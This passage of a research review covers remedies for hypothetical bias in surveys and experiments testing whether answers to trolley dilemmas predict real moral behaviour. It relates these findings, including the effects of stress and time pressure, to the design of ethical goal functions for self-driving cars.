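Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk scripts lower stated values by about 20%. Crane reports that their earlier meta-analysis found that cheap talk closes 41% of the gap between stated and real payments. The two figures are consistent. For example, if people say they would pay $20 but actually pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated value to $15.90, a drop of about 20%.

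Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga's 2025 review, *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, found twelve choice experiments that tested cheap talk and had published scripts. Cheap talk was effective in three, had mixed results in four and showed no benefit in five. Penn and Hu found that it works better where the gap between hypothetical and real choices is larger, which may partly explain the variation.

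**Certainty questions** ask people how sure they are of a choice they have just made. The researcher then typically changes unsure purchases to "would not buy". According to Crane, this removed 99% of the gap on average. In a later meta-analysis, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) also found it more effective than cheap talk, but warned that it can overcorrect.

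The average of 99% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on how sure the researcher requires respondents to be before counting a stated purchase. A stricter cutoff turns more purchases into refusals and so lowers the estimate further. Researchers can find a cutoff that works by comparing the results with real payments, but without that comparison they can't tell whether the correction has gone too far. In one study of flood protection that Haghani and colleagues describe, allowing for uncertainty even increased people's estimated willingness to pay.

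**Making answers count** can mean carrying out one of the participant's choices, or convincing participants that a company or government will use the results. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers removed 95% of the gap. But in *Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques*, Penn, Hu and Ye (2024) tested several remedies against real payments for battery recycling containers in the United States and China, and neither this kind of message nor cheap talk worked in either country. Certainty questions could help, but they could also overcorrect, especially in China. The study covered only one product, but it included a real benchmark, which many other tests lack.

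An **oath** is a promise to answer honestly. In an auction experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues, people who had taken an oath bid more sincerely than people with real money at stake. The evidence from choice experiments is weaker. In three of the four studies that Haghani and colleagues found, the oath did not change what people said they would pay, and none of those three included real payments for comparison.

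**Truth-telling scores** reward honesty without carrying out anyone's choice. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so under the method's assumptions an honest answer has the best chance of scoring well, even for somebody who expects to be in the minority. When Menapace and Raffaelli compared the method with real purchases in a grocery shop, it reduced the bias but did not remove it.

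**Anchoring on real choices** means asking people about variations on a choice they have already made. A commuter who drove to work might be asked whether they would still have driven if the journey had taken ten minutes longer or the bus had been cheaper. Chiu and Guevara tried this with commuters in 2019. An ordinary survey undervalued the commuters' time, as in California, but the values from the anchored questions could not be distinguished statistically from those estimated from real journeys. The anchored model also predicted real journeys better. Haghani and colleagues consider the approach promising but found very few tests of it.

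### Which remedies suit a survey about harm?

Researchers can't carry out a randomly chosen answer if that would mean hitting someone with a car. But they can tell respondents that a regulator or manufacturer will see the results, if that is true. This would give respondents a reason to take the task seriously, but also a reason to answer strategically.

Cheap talk in its usual form makes little sense here. "Pay" is the most frequent word in the scripts that Xhakollari and colleagues collected, and the scripts work by telling people which way to adjust their answers. Nobody knows which way people should adjust their answers about a child's trauma and a red light. A neutral version is possible, such as the script used in one Italian food study, which only warned that people sometimes answer differently in questionnaires, for example to make a good impression, and asked for honesty. It is unclear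 whether that would help. Five of the twelve tested scripts didn't work, including one that repeatedly used the words "socially desirable" and did not have "pay" among its most frequent words.

Oaths and truth-telling scores require neither a price nor a real victim, so a survey about harm could use both. But they only address dishonesty, and someone can swear an oath sincerely and still misjudge what they would do while driving. Giving people a night to think is equally easy, and has lowered stated payments by up to about 40% in health surveys. But lower answers are not always more accurate. In a study of cash payments for better hygiene in Africa, people understated how much money it would take to persuade them, and those who had time to think understated it more.

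Asking participants how certain they are of each answer could help separate real disagreement between them from guessing. The model's scale could also vary with these ratings, so that unsure answers are treated as noisier. In shopping surveys, researchers usually recode unsure purchases as refusals, but recoding unsure answers as "neither" in the car survey would be arbitrary, because a car that cannot avoid harm has no such option.

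Researchers cannot anchor questions about fatal dilemmas on real choices, because almost nobody has faced such a dilemma. They could do so for the less severe half of the goal function. Many drivers have exceeded a speed limit, used a bus lane to get round an obstacle or braked hard for a distracted pedestrian. A researcher could start from such an event and ask what would have changed the driver's decision. This would require different participants, because few people in the original survey travelled mainly by car.

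## Do answers to moral dilemmas predict what people do?

The comparisons in the previous section mostly concern things that people buy, travel on or vote about. When a car cannot avoid harm, the choice is closer to a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone must either let several people be harmed or actively harm fewer. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Psychologists call diverting the trolley the utilitarian or consequentialist choice, because it minimises harm, and leaving it alone the deontological choice, because it respects a rule against harming people. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the lever but disapprove of pushing the man.

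For decades, nearly everybody who studied moral dilemmas used imaginary victims. A few teams have since used real ones, replacing death with electric shocks, missed meals or lost money. They have tested whether the share of people who divert the harm changes when the harm is real, and whether the people who say they would divert it are the ones who do.

The simplest vaccine model was roughly right about the average but could not tell individuals apart. A survey can also be badly wrong about the average but still informative about individuals. Suppose 34 people in 100 say in a survey that they would refuse to divert the harm, but only 16 refuse in reality. If all 16 are among the 34, nearly half of those who said they would refuse do so, and nobody else does.

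### Shocks for money and meals for orphans

In 2012, FeldmanHall and colleagues had people choose between money and sparing someone else a mild electric shock. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) summarises their finding that people said they would give up more money to spare others than they actually gave up when the shocks were real. In the wildlife campaign described in the previous section, people were also more generous in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

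In that experiment, conscience conflicted with self-interest, whereas people in a sacrificial dilemma usually gain nothing either way. Gold and colleagues tested a choice closer to the trolley problem, using meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. If participants did nothing, five children would each lose a meal. If they clicked a switch, one other child would lose a meal instead. In the real version, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch. In the hypothetical version, 91% and 73% predicted they would.

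Both groups were less willing to intervene when the meals were real. Most British participants still favoured the switch, so a machine that follows the majority would make the same choice in either version. Chinese participants favoured it by nearly three to one in the hypothetical version but split evenly in the real one, which would leave the machine with no majority to follow.

The same team also compared what people did with what they considered permissible. Participants watched an animation and could save the five meals either by clicking a switch or, in a version of the footbridge dilemma, by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. As in ordinary trolley research, significantly more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photo, but there was no significant difference in how often people did each. Colman and colleagues warn that this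 doesn't prove there was no difference. They also report that people's judgements of what was right were related to what they did.

Judgements can also change when the event is real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) includes a scenario whose victims were quiz contestants who stood to lose their winnings, and reports that people judged it differently when it was real than when it was hypothetical.

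### The mouse experiment

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, wanted a dilemma that involved physical harm to victims in the room. They used mice because human victims would have had to consent to the shocks, and a victim's consent changes the dilemma.

208 students answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the victim in each. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time, to face the real dilemma. They saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never actually shocked any mice. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, read a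 description of the laboratory scene and said whether they would press the button.

When the choice was hypothetical, 34% of people said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% did so in the laboratory. People were more willing to intervene when the choice seemed real, the reverse of what happened with the meals.

| Participants and harm | Would divert the harm on paper | Diverted it in the "real" version |
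|---|---|---|
| British, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese, children's meals | 73% | 49% |
| Students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |

The two experiments differed in many ways that could explain this. Colman and colleagues suggest that people may treat mice differently from children. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets argue that losing a benefit is unlike suffering pain. The children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so they gained overall whatever participants chose. They were also on another continent and would miss their meals weeks later, while the mice were in the room. Because of these differences, nobody can use either result to correct a survey about cars.

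Bostyn and colleagues tested whether the hypothetical dilemmas predicted individual choices by calculating an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing the button are multiplied when a person's average rating goes up by one unit. A value of 1 means there is no link. The odds ratio was 2.14 (p = .030) for the students who only imagined the mice and 1.35 (p = .406, not statistically significant) for those in the laboratory. An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise the chance of pressing from 84%, the laboratory average, to about 88%.

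The ratings did predict other things about the real choice. Students who had been more willing to sacrifice somebody in the hypothetical dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so faster.

Personality measures predicted behaviour less well than earlier research suggested. Students with more psychopathic traits and students who enjoy effortful thinking were more willing to sacrifice someone in hypothetical dilemmas, but neither trait significantly predicted what they did to the mice. Psychologists had debated whether utilitarian answers reflect a lack of empathy. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that students who pressed the button were trying to reduce harm.

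It is less clear whether the participants believed the choice was real. When the researchers asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Colman and colleagues note that Milgram's obedience experiments, which also used fake shocks, are famous, and wonder whether the experimenters were deceived rather than the participants.

Bostyn and colleagues reply that only 12 people had been completely sure, and that the average discomfort was 5.34 on a seven-point scale. Their results were also similar without the most sceptical participants. Hindsight may have inflated the 55% figure, because people answered after the timer had run out and no shock had come. Still, many participants probably weighed a shock that they thought might not come, so the experiment compared an imagined choice with one whose outcome was uncertain.

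### The argument over what the mice showed

In 2019, the same journal published four commentaries on the claim that hypothetical dilemmas did not predict real behaviour. In one, Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant link in the hypothetical group and no significant link in the real one, as Bostyn and colleagues had, doesn't show that the two links differ. Showing that requires combining the groups and testing whether the strength of the link depends on which group a person was in. Evans and Brandt did this and found no significant difference.

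A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the laboratory. This range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.14, the value in the hypothetical group. The estimate is imprecise partly because only about 31 students refused to press the button.

Bostyn and Roets accept the criticism and agree that their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. They maintain that the real-life group alone was large enough to give at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as 2.14. But the width of the interval implies a chance of only a little over 50%. The two figures may differ because they assume different units for the ratings. In either case, the data cannot rule out a moderate link.

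The two sides also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how far data should shift belief from one hypothesis towards another. Evans and Brandt got 3.47 in favour of no difference between the groups, which is usually considered moderate evidence. Bostyn and Roets used a different calculation, covering every case in which the link is stronger in the hypothetical group, and got 5.11. They conclude that a stronger hypothetical link is about 1.5 times as credible as no difference, but that neither Bayes factor is strong enough to settle the question.

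Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, objected to the measure. The students had given two ratings for each dilemma, one for sacrificing the victim and one for refusing to. The original analysis concentrated on the first, which isn't enough to tell which option a person favours. Someone who rates sacrifice 3 and refusal 1 leans towards sacrifice, but someone who rates them 3 and 5 leans towards refusing.

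Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted one rating from the other. The difference predicted real choices with an odds ratio of 1.56 and a p-value of .077, just above the usual threshold for significance. They argue for a one-sided test because the expected direction was clear, and that test would make the result significant (p = .038). The Bayes factor in favor of no link fell from 5.61 in the original analysis to 0.95, which is practically no evidence either way.

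Bostyn and Roets object that the difference score is zero both for someone who finds both options fine and for someone who finds both appalling. They also object that it assumes the two ratings vary equally, which they did not, and that the original statistical model already contained both ratings. The last point is fair, but the original paper tested the ratings one at a time, and the practical question is whether they predict the choice together. Bostyn and Roets add that even if there were a small effect, hypothetical dilemmas would have "little predictive value" for behaviour.

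In 2019, the most reasonable reading was that the link between people's answers to moral dilemmas and their behaviour was probably not strong and might not exist. One experiment with a single yes-or-no choice per person could hardly show more. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed" and notes that many studies observed each behaviour only once. A single choice depends partly on chance, such as a moment's hesitation while the timer runs down, and this weakens any measured link even if people's underlying inclinations are stable.

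### What are dilemmas for?

Plunkett and Greene also think critics misunderstand the purpose of trolley dilemmas. They see the dilemmas as most useful for learning how moral thinking works in everyone, by contrasting cases such as the lever and the footbridge. If everybody approved of pulling the lever and nobody approved of the push, there would be no differences between people to predict, but the contrast would still need explaining. They compare the complaint to criticising an optical illusion for not predicting how good somebody's eyesight is.

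Bostyn and Roets agree that dilemmas can be valuable without predicting behaviour. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer a related defence, that people often judge moral decisions they will never have to make. But Bostyn and Roets note that their own main comparison, between the hypothetical and the real mice, also contrasted two cases.

Plunkett and Greene's defence helps psychologists more than engineers, because anybody building an ethical goal function still needs to know whether people would make the same choices in reality. A function with one set of weights for everybody does not have to predict individuals, though. For such a function, the more worrying result is the change in the average, from 34% refusing in the hypothetical group to 16% in the real-life group, which the statistical arguments about individuals don't affect. This comparison has its own weaknesses. The 83 students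 in the hypothetical group were those left over after the researchers had filled the real-life group, and they answered straight after ten other dilemmas, whereas the real-life group had a break of at least a week.

### Real shocks to people

The team later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025). In two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a real electric shock, which was painful but safe, or to have a third person receive it instead.

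The lead researcher describes the procedure for general readers in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* (Bostyn). Participants first answered traditional dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they came to a laboratory where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Participants could do nothing, or go over to the third person, make eye contact and press a button attached to that person's shoulder. They then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

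This time the hypothetical answers did predict what people did. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the answers predicted behaviour "moderately", while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions could fit the same number. A correlation of 0.3, for example, is respectable for a psychological questionnaire but leaves 91% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

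This result fits the data from the mouse experiment quite well, because its interval was wide enough to include a modest link. It does contradict the strongest reading of that experiment, that answers to dilemmas have nothing to do with real choices. The new experiment also had four times as many participants, and they had less reason to doubt that the shocks were real, at least in the second round, when they had just watched some.

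The experiment has a weakness that the researchers identified in 2018, when they decided against using human victims because willing ones would distort the dilemma. The people in the chairs were working with the researchers. Participants may have felt freer to choose a victim who had evidently agreed to sit there with electrodes attached. This makes the experiment less like a road accident, where the victims have not consented.

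In the first study the researchers varied how close participants were to the people who might be shocked, and in the second they varied the victims' gender. Neither made a significant difference. The result for distance is slight evidence against the idea that the mouse and meal experiments disagreed because of physical closeness, though distance within a laboratory is a poor substitute for the distance between Europe and Uganda.

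### Why a third of people changed their minds

When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues report that people switched primarily to spread the pain fairly. Someone who had sent the shock to the single person in the first round might spare that person in the second because it was the others' turn.

Bostyn writes that knowing a person's first decision "told us nothing" about the second, although two-thirds of people made the same decision twice. Both can be true if a large majority choose the same option in each round. Suppose that 80% choose to shock the single person each time, and that the two decisions are unrelated. Then 64% would choose that option twice and 4% would choose the other option twice, so 68% would repeat their decision.

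Switching limits how accurately any fixed description of a person's values can predict their choices. A model that always predicts the same choice for a given person will get one of the two choices wrong for everyone who switches. With a third of people switching, it would get at most five in six choices right. A model that took account of who had already suffered could do better.

Aliman and Kester's framework would allow for this, because its scores can depend on the situation before the action as well as on the outcome. The survey that produced the goal function for cars had no attribute for earlier events. That may matter little in a single accident, but it could matter more for a fleet if its cars kept resolving the same kind of conflict to the disadvantage of the same kind of person.

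Participants also gave reasons that a table of outcomes would not include. Some thought two people could bear the pain better because they had each other, while the third was already alone. Others wanted to leave things to fate to avoid responsibility for choosing a victim. Somebody who lets two people be shocked for either reason looks the same in the data as somebody who follows a strict rule against causing harm. Two participants can therefore have the same attribute weights but disagree when the situation changes, for instance if the two victims sit in separate rooms.

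### Answers from four or five years earlier

The experiments so far left at most a few weeks between the questionnaire and the real choice. Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) tested a much longer gap. He used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit 301 people who had answered six life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier.

In the new task, every participant started with a $1 bonus, and the trolley threatened other participants' bonuses, pictured as bags on the main track and the side track. Doing nothing would destroy the bags on the main track, and pulling the lever would destroy those on the side track. Each track held 0, 1, 3 or 5 bags, which gave 15 combinations after Dickinson excluded the one with no bags on either track. He then picked one combination at random to count for real and formed groups of participants. In each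 group, one randomly chosen person's decision determined which of the others lost their bonuses, while the decision-maker's own bonus was safe.

Using several combinations separated kinds of behaviour that the standard dilemma mixes together. Somebody who leaves five bags to be destroyed when the side track holds one may be following a principle against causing harm, but that principle doesn't explain leaving them when the side track is empty. Dickinson sorted people by what they did across the combinations, sorted their old answers the same way, and estimated how much more likely people were to show each kind of behaviour if their answers had shown it years before.

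| Behaviour in the new task | Increase in probability if the person had behaved this way on paper | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least once did nothing when the main track held more bags | 18 points | .035 |
| At least once pulled the lever when the side track held as many bags or more | 13 points | .072 |
| At least once pulled the lever when the side track held more bags | 5 points | Not significant |
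| Always destroyed as few bags as possible when the numbers differed | 13 points | .003 |
| The same, counting only combinations with bags on both tracks | 7 points | .058 |

Dickinson had registered the predictions in advance, which justifies the one-sided tests. With the more common two-sided tests, only the fourth result would be significant at the usual 5% level.

It is remarkable that answers to a few imaginary dilemmas predict anything five years later, but the details make the finding less relevant to hard moral choices. The 18-point increase rests on very few people. Judging from the published percentages, only about 14 of the 301 participants showed that behaviour. The fourth result covers 12 combinations, and in six of them one track was empty, so nobody had to be sacrificed. When Dickinson counted only combinations with bags on both tracks, the increase fell to 7 points and was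 no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Some of the link could come from people who read carelessly in both studies, although Dickinson controlled for how reflectively they think.

Answers to the old dilemmas also contained little information about how each person weighed a larger group against a smaller one. As Dickinson lists them, only one of the six dilemmas put people on both tracks in unequal numbers, with two on the main track and one on the side track. The other five had either nobody on the side track or equal numbers on both.

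The sample was unusual too. Many of the original participants had left the platform, and about 80% of those who took part came from the extremes of a personality scale. Dickinson wanted to compare people with "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, with people with more benevolent ones. As with the mice, these traits mostly failed to predict the real choices as he expected. One result was the opposite of what he predicted, with people with darker traits less likely to stand by while more bonuses were destroyed.

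Dickinson also measured cognitive reflection, using six questions that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. People who scored higher were less likely to count as utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas but more likely to when real bonuses were at stake. Researchers who used the hypothetical answers to predict who makes utilitarian choices with real bonuses would therefore get this relationship backwards.

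There are still few replications, though Bostyn's team published one of the mouse experiment in 2025. Dickinson describes the results of this line of research as mixed. He also cites his earlier work with Masclet, in which answers to hypothetical trolley problems predicted antisocial choices in a different task with real payments.

### From predicting choices to testing weights

Dickinson's task is better suited than the others to testing a model built from attribute weights, because it varied the number of bags and so let him estimate how strongly people responded to each additional one. The same loss counted for more when a person had to act to cause it. An extra bag on the side track discouraged people from pulling the lever more than an extra bag on the main track encouraged them to pull it, and people were also much less likely to pull it when the tracks held equal numbers.

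The survey about cars could not detect this kind of asymmetry, because it presented two outcomes without specifying which would happen if the car continued on its course. A car has a default too, such as staying in its lane and braking. If people judge harm from swerving more severely than harm from staying in lane, a formula that leaves this out could produce a swerve that most of them would reject.

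Dickinson compared old and new choices by type, but did not check whether people traded one loss against another at the same rate in hypothetical choices as with real money. The other experiments described here did not check this either. They varied the number of victims, the victims' identity or the means of harming them, but did not set two different kinds of harm against each other, whereas the survey did so with a child's trauma and a red light. A direct test would give people the same combinations twice, once with imaginary and once with real consequences, and compare the ratios between the weights. Small payments, delays and mild discomfort would be enough to start with.

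## Why do people choose differently when a choice is real or hurried?

British and Chinese participants were less willing to redirect harm when children's meals were really at stake, while students in Belgium were more willing when the mice were in front of them. A cause that always makes people more willing, or always less willing, cannot explain both results. Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes, and experiments have isolated many of them.

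### Free answers and good impressions

People answering a survey can pick the option they think is right without giving anything up. This should make them look less selfish in surveys than in life. In a test described in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (Batson and Thompson, 2001), participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and unrewarded. Between 70% and 80% took the rewarded task, but fewer than 10% later said that this had been the most moral choice.

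Self-interest can't explain the results with the meals or the mice, because participants gained nothing either way. It could matter a great deal for cars, since a real driver's own life may be at risk.

The wish to look good is a separate cause because it depends on an audience, even if only oneself. Batson and Thompson sometimes gave participants a coin to toss. Of those who tossed it, 85% to 90% still got the better task, far more than expected by chance. Many of them apparently wanted to seem fair without risking the worse task.

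Bostyn and colleagues suggest that "virtue signaling" may influence hypothetical answers more than real behaviour. In Medical Xpress (2018), Bostyn suggests that people can pick the socially acceptable option when the choice has no consequences for them. But which option looks good depends on the audience. Rom and Conway (2018), in *The Strategic Moral Self*, found that people who had a reason to seem warm were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, while people who had a reason to seem competent were more likely to accept it.

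The mouse experiment is hard to explain by a wish to make a good impression. The experimenter stayed in the room during the real choice, so those students had more of an audience than the ones who filled in a questionnaire. If refusing to harm makes a better impression, they should have refused more often, but they refused half as often. They may, however, have thought that the experimenter would admire them for sparing the five mice.

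### Predicting oneself while calm

Bostyn points out that people who answer a hypothetical dilemma are also predicting their own behaviour. The economist George Loewenstein argued that calm people do this badly when the real situation would be emotional, because they underestimate how strongly fear, pain or hunger will affect them. He called this the hot-cold empathy gap.

In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) asked people to judge harsh interrogation methods, including exposure to cold. People who answered with an arm in ice water judged the cold to be more painful, and were more inclined to condemn its use, than people with an arm in lukewarm water. Those who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier answered much like people who had never felt it, so a recent memory of the pain had little effect on their judgments.

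The direction of the error depends on which emotion people underestimate. People who underestimate their fear of being hurt will protect themselves more in reality than they predicted. Those who underestimate how terrible it feels to hurt somebody will refuse to do it more often, and those who underestimate their distress at seeing five victims in danger will intervene more often.

People also misjudge how morally they will act. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave students a maths test with a supposed glitch that let them see the answers. Other students only read about the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted. They also showed more physical signs of emotion, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, and these signs statistically accounted for much of the difference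 between predicted and actual cheating.

Epley and Dunning (2000) found the opposite error in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*. Of the students they asked about an upcoming charity sale, 83% predicted they would buy a daffodil, but only 43% did. On average, the students expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one, which was much closer to the truth. People may therefore underestimate how often they will resist a temptation that would make them feel guilty, but overestimate how often they will do a good deed that takes money and effort.

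### Details the scenario leaves out

A written dilemma gives a few facts and leaves people to imagine the rest. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people gave up less money to prevent real shocks than they said they would. In a second study, the researchers kept the choice hypothetical but described it more fully. With each addition, people's answers moved closer to the real behaviour. Part of the gap therefore came from details missing from the scenario, and the researchers could reduce it without using real shocks.

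In the experiment with shocks to people, some participants changed their decision so that the pain would be shared out. A single dilemma can't reveal this concern because nobody in it has suffered yet. Bostyn and Roets have since written series of dilemmas with the same potential victims throughout, so a questionnaire can include harm from earlier choices.

Written dilemmas usually also remove doubt about the outcome. In the trolley problem, five people will certainly die unless someone pulls the lever, and the lever will certainly work. In *Nautilus* magazine, Sedacca describes research by Kortenkamp and Moore on moral judgments when outcomes are uncertain. Weighing consequences requires knowing them, so people who are unsure may feel safer following a rule. Real drivers should therefore be more inclined to obey the law than hypothetical choices between definite injuries suggest.

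### Three kinds of pressure

Gros and colleagues warn that their survey may not match decisions made under real-world pressure. This pressure takes at least three forms, since a driver in an emergency has little time, is probably frightened and may have to answer for the result. Experiments can vary these separately.

Researchers often study fear, or at least stress, with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stern judges. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes two experiments in which people faced moral dilemmas after this test. In one, stressed people were less willing to sacrifice somebody in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. In the other, they followed moral rules more closely and had a stronger general preference for doing nothing. Stress therefore seems to increase refusals, although worrying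 about a speech is different from being afraid of killing someone.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) isolated the fear of blame in *Shifting the Blame*. A participant could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let somebody else decide. Participants handed over the decision much more often when the people who might lose out could punish whoever they held responsible. Fear of blame should therefore make people avoid deciding. Some participants in the experiment with shocks to people gave a similar reason for leaving the outcome to fate.

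### Does hurry make people refuse?

According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential dual-process theory of moral judgment, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, while concluding that five lives outweigh one takes slower, more effortful reasoning. Pulling a lever causes a much weaker reaction, which would explain why more people approve of it. If the theory is right, people who have no time to reason should more often refuse to push.

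Some early experiments supported this. Suter and Hertwig hurried some of their 67 participants and found that they more often refused to sacrifice someone in dilemmas like the footbridge. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* also found that time limits reduced approval of sacrifice, but it points out a simpler explanation, that hurried people may just say "no" to difficult questions. In most dilemmas, saying "no" also means doing nothing and following the rule against harm, so the result can't show whether people preferred saying "no", doing nothing or following the rule.

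A much larger experiment found no statistically significant overall effect of hurry. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 2016) gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group approved of sacrifice 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the others. In the footbridge dilemma, where the theory predicts that hurry will reduce approval most, hurry raised approval from 15% to 25%.

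However, the 35-second limit may not have rushed people much. Judging from the published percentages, for any given dilemma only about 20 of the 543 people with a time limit failed to answer. Tinghög and colleagues did show that time pressure made people answer a puzzle about jellybeans more intuitively, but the limit for that puzzle was 7 seconds.

Tests with tighter time limits have not settled whether hurrying changes people's choices. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, people who had 8 seconds to read and respond to each dilemma did not choose differently from people with unlimited time. But the groups had only 25 and 28 people, so the researchers would probably have missed anything smaller than a large effect.

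Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the reverse of what the theory predicts. They asked 119 female students in Japan about the standard trolley dilemma. The students favoured sacrifice 52.9% of the time when they answered quickly, 43.7% after thinking and 37.0% after a group discussion.

Researchers can also interrupt reasoning by giving people a second task. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the dual-process theory, describes an experiment in which Greene's team had people read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed decisions to sacrifice somebody by about three-quarters of a second but did not make them less common. Other researchers found that people approved of sacrifice more often after solving puzzles that encourage reflection. Both results have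 proved difficult to replicate, including when Cova and colleagues repeated the two experiments with 85 and 298 people.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, distracting tasks, mental exhaustion or instructions to think in a certain way. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts but was not statistically significant, even for dilemmas like the footbridge.

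*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a larger meta-analysis of 731 effects from 139 studies, did find a small but significant tendency for intuition to favour rules, according to one of its authors, posting online as rmrahal (2025). The two results are compatible, since pooling more data makes a small effect easier to detect. But an effect this small could hardly account for the large change in the mouse experiment, which went in the opposite direction.

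Rehren also left out studies that asked people what they would do, and counted only judgments of what is right or acceptable. Much of this evidence is therefore about how hurry changes judgments, and may not apply to behaviour. Tinghög and colleagues did include a real choice, in which participants could keep a small sum or give it to charity. Of the people with 7 seconds to decide, 44.1% gave it away, compared with 46.3% of those who had to wait, which was not a significant difference.

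When nothing was at stake, hurry did make people more willing to help. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) had 150 people imagine everyday situations in which they could drop an important task to help somebody. Participants who had 3 seconds or 1.9 seconds to choose more often said they would help than those with no time limit. The charity experiment differed from this one in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a hurried survey may exaggerate how kind hurried people really are.

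Time pressure can also make choices less considered without making them consistently kinder or harsher. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people played a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them, and could then punish the partner. Hurried players punished exploitation less and cooperation more, and they became more likely to punish regardless of what the partner had done. In a logit model, this would appear partly as a lower scale and partly as a constant preference for punishing.

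### Dual-process theory and the mice

The mouse experiment raises a different problem for the dual-process theory. A real victim should provoke more emotion than an imaginary one. If emotion makes people refuse to do harm, more people should have refused in the laboratory than on paper, but fewer did. Bostyn and colleagues consider this evidence against the theory. They add that researchers had supported the theory with a link between choosing sacrifice on paper and enjoying effortful thinking, but this link disappeared in the laboratory.

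Plunkett and Greene reply that the best evidence for the theory comes from patients and experimental subjects whose emotion or reasoning is altered. For example, people with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approve of pushing the man off the footbridge more often than other people do. They also think the students' doubts and reaction times fit the theory, since reluctant students would have to overcome an emotional reaction before pressing the button.

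The theory's defenders can also point out that the students redirected a shock by pressing a button, which is more like pulling the lever than pushing the man. The theory predicts only a weak reaction against acting in such cases, so it gives no reason to expect more refusals in the laboratory. But this doesn't explain why there were fewer, because the hypothetical group considered the same button. Bostyn and colleagues make a similar point.

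A revised version of the theory can explain the result more easily. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people answered dilemmas while doing a demanding memory task. Even those who refused to sacrifice anyone were less confident when refusing would let more people die, and the memory task did not change this. They seemed to feel that the larger number mattered without reasoning about it. If both responses are intuitive, seeing five frightened mice could strengthen the urge to help them more than seeing one mouse strengthens the urge not to harm it.

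This version could explain an increase in refusals just as easily, so it can't predict the direction of the change unless someone first measures how strongly people react to each group of victims. The experiment with shocks to people is better suited to this than the one with mice, because participants had to face the person they chose to harm.

### What can a driver decide in an emergency?

All these experiments give people a description of the options before they choose, but a driver has to discover the options first. *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (Green, 2000), a review of braking studies, estimates that drivers need about 0.7 seconds to start braking when they know what is coming, but about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them.

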